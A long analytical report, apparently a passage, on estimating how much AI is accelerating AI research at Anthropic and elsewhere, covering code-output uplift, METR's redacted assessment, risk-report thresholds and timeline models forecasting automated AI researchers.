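| Complements | 0.5 | 23.3 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| In between (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Substitutes | 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The close agreement is partly luck. In Kwa's model the two effects cancel almost exactly when M is near e², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If code output had risen twentyfold, the same range of σ would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. The method will therefore become less precise as code output grows, unless labs also publish how much of their researchers' time still goes into coding, which would show roughly which row of the table applies.

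### How the answer could fall below 2

The calculation assumes that a line of code today is worth as much as a line from 2024, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. METR's early-2025 trial allows a rough check, because ten of the developers completed issues both with and without AI. They wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on the issues where they could use it, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the 8-fold rise in lines of code by 1.8 leaves a rise of about 4.4-fold in useful code, and the simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1.

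Kwa reasonably replies that verbosity would explain little of the most recent growth in Anthropic's code output, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level. AI was probably already writing most of the company's code when output stood at 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. He acknowledges that code could become more bloated if researchers stop reading it.

AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa's example of low-value work at METR is a tool nobody would have written by hand, which diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. He modelled this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assuming that AI helps much less with the latter. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. When he also corrected for verbosity, it fell to between 1.8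 and 2.1.

All these versions assume that researchers divide their time sensibly. Researchers may write more code because coding with AI is fun, and Kwa expects this distortion to grow as AI improves. Rush gives more weight to such problems. He argues that if AI code is one and a half times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush still finds an uplift of 2 plausible, but objects to inferring so much from a single measure.

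The estimate could just as easily be too low, because the formula assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2. Given Rush's doubts and the uncertainty about β, the code figures support a substantial uplift, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish an uplift of 1.6 from one of 3.

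### Amdahl's law and the slowest steps

When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the total gain. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose a project takes ten days, of which researchers spend five writing code, two reviewing it and three deciding what to do. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, it takes about 0.6 days instead of five, so the whole project takes 5.6 days and is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the other five days would remain, so the project could be at most twice as fast.

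The slower steps can also take longer than before. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was producing much more code. If review in this example takes three days instead of two, the project takes 6.6 days and the speed-up falls to 1.5. Claude now automatically reviews every proposed change at Anthropic. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it can do some of the human reviewers' work but not yet all of it.

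By the same arithmetic, a large speedup on one step can barely shorten a whole project. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But if this kind of optimisation takes up 5% of a research project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.05 times as fast.

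Progress has been uneven across the steps of research. In OpenAI's records, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI also reports that someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. As agents take over the easier steps, people will spend more of their time on the ones that agents do badly.

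Amdahl's law gives a lower figure than Kwa's formula for the same inputs, 1.8 instead of 2.8, because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Under that assumption, a researcher who once spent half their time coding could at most double their output of useful code, since each piece still needs as much thought. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before. Either they have found ways to do research that use far more code, or at least three-quarters of the code contributes almost nothing.

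A commenter on Kwa's note describes something closer to the pessimistic case. The commenter's team can now test product ideas more cheaply and quickly, but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Anthropic reports a similar surplus, with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. Counting code cannot show which account best fits Anthropic's research. A better test would be to count the improvements that make it into finished models and the researchers needed to produce each one.

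### From uplift to the speed of a whole lab

A lab whose researchers work twice as fast won't progress twice as fast unless it also has twice the computing power for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a rough formula, which Kwa uses to convert uplift into overall speed:

speed of research = (uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, the second term is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then multiplies the lab's speed by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the lab's speed through uplift alone, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

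| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Speed of the whole lab |
|---|---|---|
| Rush's doubts about the code | 1.6 | 1.30 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| Simple formula, 8^0.5 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Anthropic's March poll, taken literally | 4 | 2.14 |

The exponent is as uncertain as the uplift. An uplift of 2.83 would make the lab 1.5 times as fast if the exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.55, and 2.1 times as fast if it were 0.7.

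OpenAI's question about trades allows a separate estimate of the speedup. By Greenblatt's formula, a team that gives up 30% of its computing power works at 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former speed. If losing the agents would slow the team equally, the agents make it about 1.2 times as fast. The answer about headcount gives a speedup of at most 1.3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, which is close to both estimates. However, the estimates come from a different company and would be too low if researchers expected to keep older agents.

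Labs would be speeding up even without AI's help, because computing power, the second half of the formula, is also growing. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which by itself makes research 3^0.45, or about 1.6, times as fast. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5 times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but the company points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record isn't clear evidence of uplift.

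In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's effect on the speed of its research was "well short" of a doubling and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. That estimate is hard to reconcile with its staff's median answer of 4, unless the true uplift was considerably lower or computing power limits Anthropic more than Greenblatt's formula assumes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

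In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When Kwa wrote his note, Anthropic had not published the method behind its April estimate, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had discounted its staff's answers, assumed that computing power was a tighter limit, or measured something else.

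## Checking a lab's evidence from outside

Outsiders can check a company's estimate of its own acceleration only if someone independent sees the records behind it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see many of them. METR staff worked with the company's data from August 12 to October 29 and published their assessment on November 5. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to slow progress down again.

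### What METR could see

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to METR's summary of the data, which Mowshowitz quotes. It also provided historical data on how efficiently its training methods used computing power and data. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Their help was valuable, but it meant that METR depended partly on Anthropic to find and prepare the evidence.

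Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For the newest models, METR relied on Anthropic's own test scores. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for.

Anthropic also dropped a planned review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The assessment therefore can't show whether the computing power used for safety kept up as the models improved.

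### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. By this measure, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the new pace, a year brings as much progress as about 23 months did at the old pace, with an interval of about 18 to 34 months.

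| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 24 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 16 to 36 |

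The confidence interval shows how uncertain the result is under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods widen the range, mostly downwards, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. A reader who saw only the interval would be too confident that progress had sped up by at least half.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower result when all developers are included. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its own scores the better guide. By contrast, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index compared with Epoch AI's independent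 one. An outside group could test this by running the same public benchmarks on every company's models, including the unreleased ones.

The newest points on the trend come from three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and they finished training between July and October. METR's conclusion is therefore partly about models that nobody outside the company could test when the assessment appeared.

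METR's overall figure of about 2 is a judgement that also draws on evidence it could not publish. METR says a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to give diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. After seeing the internal data, most project staff accepted that the pace had roughly doubled, although the team still disagreed. Their figure is slightly above the index result and well above the 1.4 for all developers, so the private evidence presumably supported the higher estimates.

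The judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. METR warns that progress on other work may have sped up less. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

None of these measurements shows why the pace changed. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this figure partly by ruling out other explanations.

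The most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration was extra computing power. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, Forecasting AI Futures suggested that the model might be unusually large, and that progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. Outsiders lacked reliable figures to test this. METR saw the training records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was growing each year, but it had also grown before October 2025, so the old trend already included steady growth.

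Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's response to the remaining possible explanations for the acceleration. METR argues that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but would not explain why it has lasted. This is a reasonable argument against any single event, but it is weaker against a series of them, since a lab that found several good ideas in a row could also improve quickly for a year.

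The direct evidence for AI's role is harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold uplift would make the whole lab nearly 4 times as fast (12^0.55), which is above the highest figure that METR says would not surprise it. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide speed.

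AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR about early signs that it might soon.

METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% therefore applies to October 2026 and can't be spread evenly over the year. If the total acceleration stayed near 1.9 throughout, the other causes must have faded as AI's help increased. If they didn't fade, the pace must still have been rising at the end of the period. The published figures don't show which happened.

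The speedup attributed to AI depends on what the 80% is a percentage of. One method treats the causes as factors that multiply, so AI's factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the factor for everything else is 2^0.2, or 1.15, for a total of 2. The other method divides the extra progress. Doubling the pace adds one year of progress per year, of which AI supplies 0.8, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one.

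| Total acceleration | AI's share | AI's effect if causes multiply | AI's effect if causes add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.60 |

The choice of method makes little difference near METR's central estimate, but the uncertainty about the total acceleration and AI's share of it matters much more. METR's range for the total is by itself wide enough to put AI's effect anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6.

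Kwa's July estimate from Anthropic's public code figures gives some independent support. It implied that AI made the lab about 1.7 times as fast, close to METR's implied figure, but it describes the spring rather than October, when AI was presumably helping more.

### What redaction does to the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had persuaded METR of those conclusions.

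METR lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the withheld evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

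That makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the private data had clearly supported one conclusion, a trustworthy summary would have been nearly as good as the data. But when experts disagree about what data mean, other people need to analyze the data themselves. Researchers at Epoch AI found the errors in DeepMind's published scaling law only because they could recover the original results from a chart, which nobody can do for METR's redacted evidence.

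A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 40% chance that AI has made Anthropic's progress at least one and a half times as fast. The reader also thinks METR would reach its published conclusion 80% of the time if this were true and 20% of the time if it were false. After reading METR's conclusion, the reader should raise the probability to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. If other groups could check the data, the chance of METR reaching this conclusion when it is false might fall from 20% to 5%, and the reader should then raise the probability to 91%. Redaction weakens the evidence because it makes errors more likely to go unnoticed.

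Readers can see the index results and how much they vary with the method, but much less of the reasoning behind the 80% or behind METR's statement that it found no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. The bottleneck finding matters most for forecasting, but METR isn't confident in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

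Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision and said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

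His argument is strongest for technical methods, but it can also apply to plain numbers. If a lab published a figure showing that one stage of training had sped up far more than the others, competitors would learn where to invest. This is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't rule out showing it to a second group of reviewers or to a government. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

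Other METR reviews had far fewer redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could state that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under stricter terms because Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had less confidential information they could reveal. The heavy redactions in November resulted partly from unusually deep access.

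Later assessments may be easier to check. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto their findings on risks and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. The November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it. The METR employees still don't have access to model architecture, and Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators.

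### The risk reports and the factor of two

The size of the acceleration matters for assessing risk as well as for forecasting. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section considers what could happen if AI automated research and development, and METR has reviewed that section twice.

METR's first review, in May 2026, concerned the February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research in the months since the model's release.

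METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. More seriously, METR criticized the company for concentrating on full automation and overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. Anthropic's report also relied heavily on private evidence, including internal research tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

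By August, partial acceleration had become the central issue. Anthropic has set a threshold, which Rodriguez describes as AI helping the company fit two years of research progress into one. The company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring all of its AI development. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had not reached this point and, as Benzinga reported, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

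METR disputed this in its second review, published alongside the November assessment. METR considered it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It had also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though she described this as her own reading of the documents.

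Part of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. METR's figure of 2 compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while Anthropic's August statement compares its pace with what it would have been at the same time without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and the effects of the different causes add, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate. Research is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI. The result is also about 1.7 if the effects multiply. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its old pace even if AI's contribution was somewhat less than a doubling.

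The dates differ too. Anthropic was writing about models from July, and METR's main estimate is for October. Two more unreleased models finished training in between.

By METR's central figures, Anthropic has reached the threshold if it refers to total progress and narrowly missed it if it refers only to AI's contribution. But the uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.7 and 2, so no current method could show with confidence whether the company has crossed the threshold. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, a company in this position would do better to take the promised precautions once a crossing is plausible than to wait for proof. METR described a crossing as plausible for the July models.

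McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. To resolve the disagreement, Anthropic would have to state in that analysis which comparison the threshold uses and how the company separates AI's contribution from other causes. On December 4, Kaplan published a curve showing how well Anthropic's models predict text. The curve is useful evidence about the pace of progress, but it isn't enough by itself to separate those causes.

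### Incentives and trust

Anthropic had a financial reason to make its progress look fast. When METR's assessment appeared, the company was preparing to go public later that month, in what KSL reported could be the largest initial public offering ever. In June, Tom's Hardware had made a similar point about Anthropic's figures on code and productivity, which no outsider had audited and which came out days after the company filed to go public.

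But the company also had reasons to make its progress look slower. Admitting that it had crossed the threshold would mean it should already have the extra security and monitoring in place. Evidence of rapid acceleration could encourage regulation or help competitors, and would be awkward given Amodei's essay of September 12, which urged the industry to slow down. METR found that the August risk report understated the acceleration, which is hard to explain as hype. But caution or out-of-date data could explain the understatement just as well as a wish to avoid obligations.

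Arguments about a lab's motives rarely settle how far to trust its numbers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin pointed to Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had required some sacrifice from the company, such as delaying Mythos, and observed that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them.

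METR has its own conflicts of interest. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also says it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. But an organisation concerned with AI risk also gets more attention for an alarming result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour.

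Many people in the field changed their forecasts after reading the assessment. Mowshowitz argues that they should have done so earlier, because lab employees had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up. He thinks anyone who made a large revision in November had given those warnings too little weight.

His criticism is fair about the direction of change. The size was much less clear, because someone who believed Anthropic could have reached several different estimates. In the spring, its research staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift, while the company said that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the staff figure literally, as equivalent to everyone doing four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings, and judged an effect that large very unlikely.

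METR's later estimate suggests that this scepticism was justified. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI makes a whole lab 1.74 times as fast when the uplift is 1.74^(1/0.55), or about 2.7. That is well below 4, even though the estimate is for October, when the models were considerably better than in the spring.

Anthropic's more formal estimates were closer. By autumn, the technical documents accompanying its new models put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in one case and 1.7 times in another, only slightly different from the figures METR later published.

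## Modelling when AI will automate AI research

If AI already makes a lab's research 1.7 times as fast, the speedup may soon reach 3 or 10 times, because better AI helps build even better AI. A straight trend line leaves out this feedback. To include it, forecasters build timeline models, which simulate how AI's abilities and the pace of research affect each other, and use them to estimate when AI could do the research alone.

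Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had a simpler structure. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra made several guesses about how many operations it would take to train transformative AI, mostly by analogy with the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then calculated how long it would take to reach that level if computing power and algorithms improved steadily. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the method by letting AI take over a growing share of AI research, which brought the median forecast forward by about ten years, to 2043.

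Both dates now look late. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected, and that his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data. Correcting the growth rates therefore moved the date at least as much as adding the feedback did.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project published its current model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The model simulates a leading lab and measures the ability of the lab's best AI by effective compute, E = C × S. C is training compute, and S is software efficiency, which rises as better methods get more out of each operation. For example, if C grew 2.5-fold in a year and S grew threefold, E would grow 7.5-fold.

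The modellers choose how fast computing power and staff will grow in their models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That figure is worldwide, so a lab that outbids its rivals for chips could increase its own computing power faster.

Growth in S is much harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a lab that automated its search for algorithms would speed up only part of its software progress.

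The feedback works in a cycle:

1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labour. AI can do a larger share of the coding tasks as E grows.
2. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the lab can run. Extra labour brings diminishing returns. With the default settings, ten times as much coding labour is worth only about three times as much, because people and agents working in parallel get in each other's way.
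3. Research taste determines how much the lab learns from its experiments. The original settings assumed that a one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. AI's taste improves as E grows, and AI replaces the researchers it has overtaken.
4. Experiments multiplied by taste give research effort, R, which raises S. This raises E, and the cycle begins again.

In the last step, S grows at a percentage rate proportional to R/S^β. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. If β were 1, a lab that doubled its software efficiency would need twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

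Once AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating without more computing power only if AI's taste improves fast enough to offset this difficulty. If each doubling of E multiplies taste by 2^m, it multiplies the growth rate of S by 2^(m−β), so progress accelerates when m is larger than β. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar test, in which progress accelerates if a single parameter, r, is above 1. This parameter combines the rising difficulty of research with the waste from having many researchers work in parallel.

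Nobody has measured these parameters directly. The AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI's research taste would improve from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other skills. With Eli Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20% longer than the last if only taste was improving. In the group's older AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months with Lifland's settings and 17 months in the older model. Lifland was uncertain about his settings, and when he ran simulations to reflect that, the doublings got faster in 38% of them.

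The group forecasts by running the model many times with settings drawn from ranges it finds plausible. Only some of those ranges are based on data. A 30% chance of an outcome means that it happened in 30% of the runs, so the percentage depends partly on the group's guesses.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The model also requires an estimate of how capable AI must be before a lab would rather lose its human programmers than its coding agents. The original version used METR's time horizons for this. It extended the trend until AI could do coding tasks of a required length, but nobody knows what that length should be. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his required length at an 80% success rate from three years to one in spring 2026, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast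 date about six months earlier.

The shape of the trend matters more. Kokotajlo expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite one. In December, replacing his curve with steady exponential growth delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, and a third to half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The horizon is therefore about 40 to 60 times as long on the easy-to-check tasks as on the internal ones, a difference equal to nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling.

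In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternative methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift. The revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue rises exponentially with its AI's capabilities. So far revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then works backwards to the capability required. Companies already measure revenue, which is an advantage, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research. The group also expects revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

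The group prefers coding uplift because the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to estimate than the revenue it would bring in. However, the current uplift is harder to estimate.

### A model with three parameters

Lifland and colleagues also give a version that anyone can calculate by hand. It takes today's coding uplift, U, and assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo put at 20. The subtraction matters because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so U − 1 is the extra output that AI provides. The waiting time in months is:

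T = d × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for U and five months for d. With these values, uplift rises to 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, and passes 20 a little over a month later. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table compares this with a faster and a slower case. The last column shows the results if each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

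| Uplift now | Doubling time of U − 1 | Doublings needed | Months to an uplift of 20 | Arrival, counting from August 2026 | Months if the doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 | 29 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 | about 100 |

The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. An earlier survey had found 1.25, so U − 1 had grown twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of METR's measurements in a study published in early 2026. Kokotajlo regards it as roughly a lower bound because the selection problem makes such studies understate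 the benefit.

Most of this three-year spread therefore comes from disagreement about how much AI helps a lab's programmers now. Lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.04 adds 23 months, while raising the target from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds less than four. A good measurement of today's uplift would narrow the forecast more than further debate about how productive an Automated Coder must be. The formula is especially sensitive when uplift is close to 1. If the true figure were 1.02 instead of 1.04, the wait would be five months longer, but few trials could detect so small a difference.

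The group points out that exaggeration affects the trend across surveys less than it affects the level in each one. If staff always report twice as much extra output as they get, U − 1 still doubles at the same rate. This holds only when the error is proportional to the extra output. If staff instead overstate their total output by a constant 20%, correcting for this lowers the two survey results to 1.04 and 3.3. U − 1 has then grown 56-fold rather than twelvefold, so the measured doubling time is too long.

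The table also shows how much the forecast depends on steady doubling. In the top row, AI already adds 75 times as much output as in the bottom row, yet the two dates are less than three years apart, because repeated doubling soon makes up for a lower starting point. If the doublings slow down, the top-row forecast hardly changes, but the bottom-row forecast lengthens to more than eight years. Someone who thinks AI isn't helping much yet therefore has good reason to be much less sure of the date.

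The full forecasts from August show a similar pattern. The three forecasters used the same model with different settings, and each then adjusted the result.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

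The forecasters used the same model but still disagree widely about how badly progress might stall. Their early dates for the automation of AI research differ by five months, and their late dates differ by forty years.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, all the authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts after inferring from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

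One of their methods was to filter the existing simulations, keeping only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched the estimate of 1.7. The median date at which these runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because in most of the remaining runs the speed-up had grown even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

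They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further acceleration from automation.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
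| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The six methods point to much the same period, but their agreement is less persuasive because they share inputs. The filtered model takes its 1.7 from METR, and the taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the same model. The capabilities-index method depends either on staff reports or on an assumption about when the speed-up began. Anthropic assigned the automation levels itself. A mistake in Anthropic's records, or something peculiar to Anthropic, could shift most of the estimates in the table in the same direction.

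Averaging several estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of six estimates is typically wrong by 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by 12/√6, or about 5 months. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, the average is typically wrong by about 10 months, which is only slightly better than a single estimate. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it's surely well above zero.

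The agreement in August had a similar weakness. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave almost the same date for an Automated Coder. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the results, which gives some protection against choosing numbers to fit a conclusion. But he made all the guesses from one general view of AI progress, and each method used the same projections for computing power and the same feedback.

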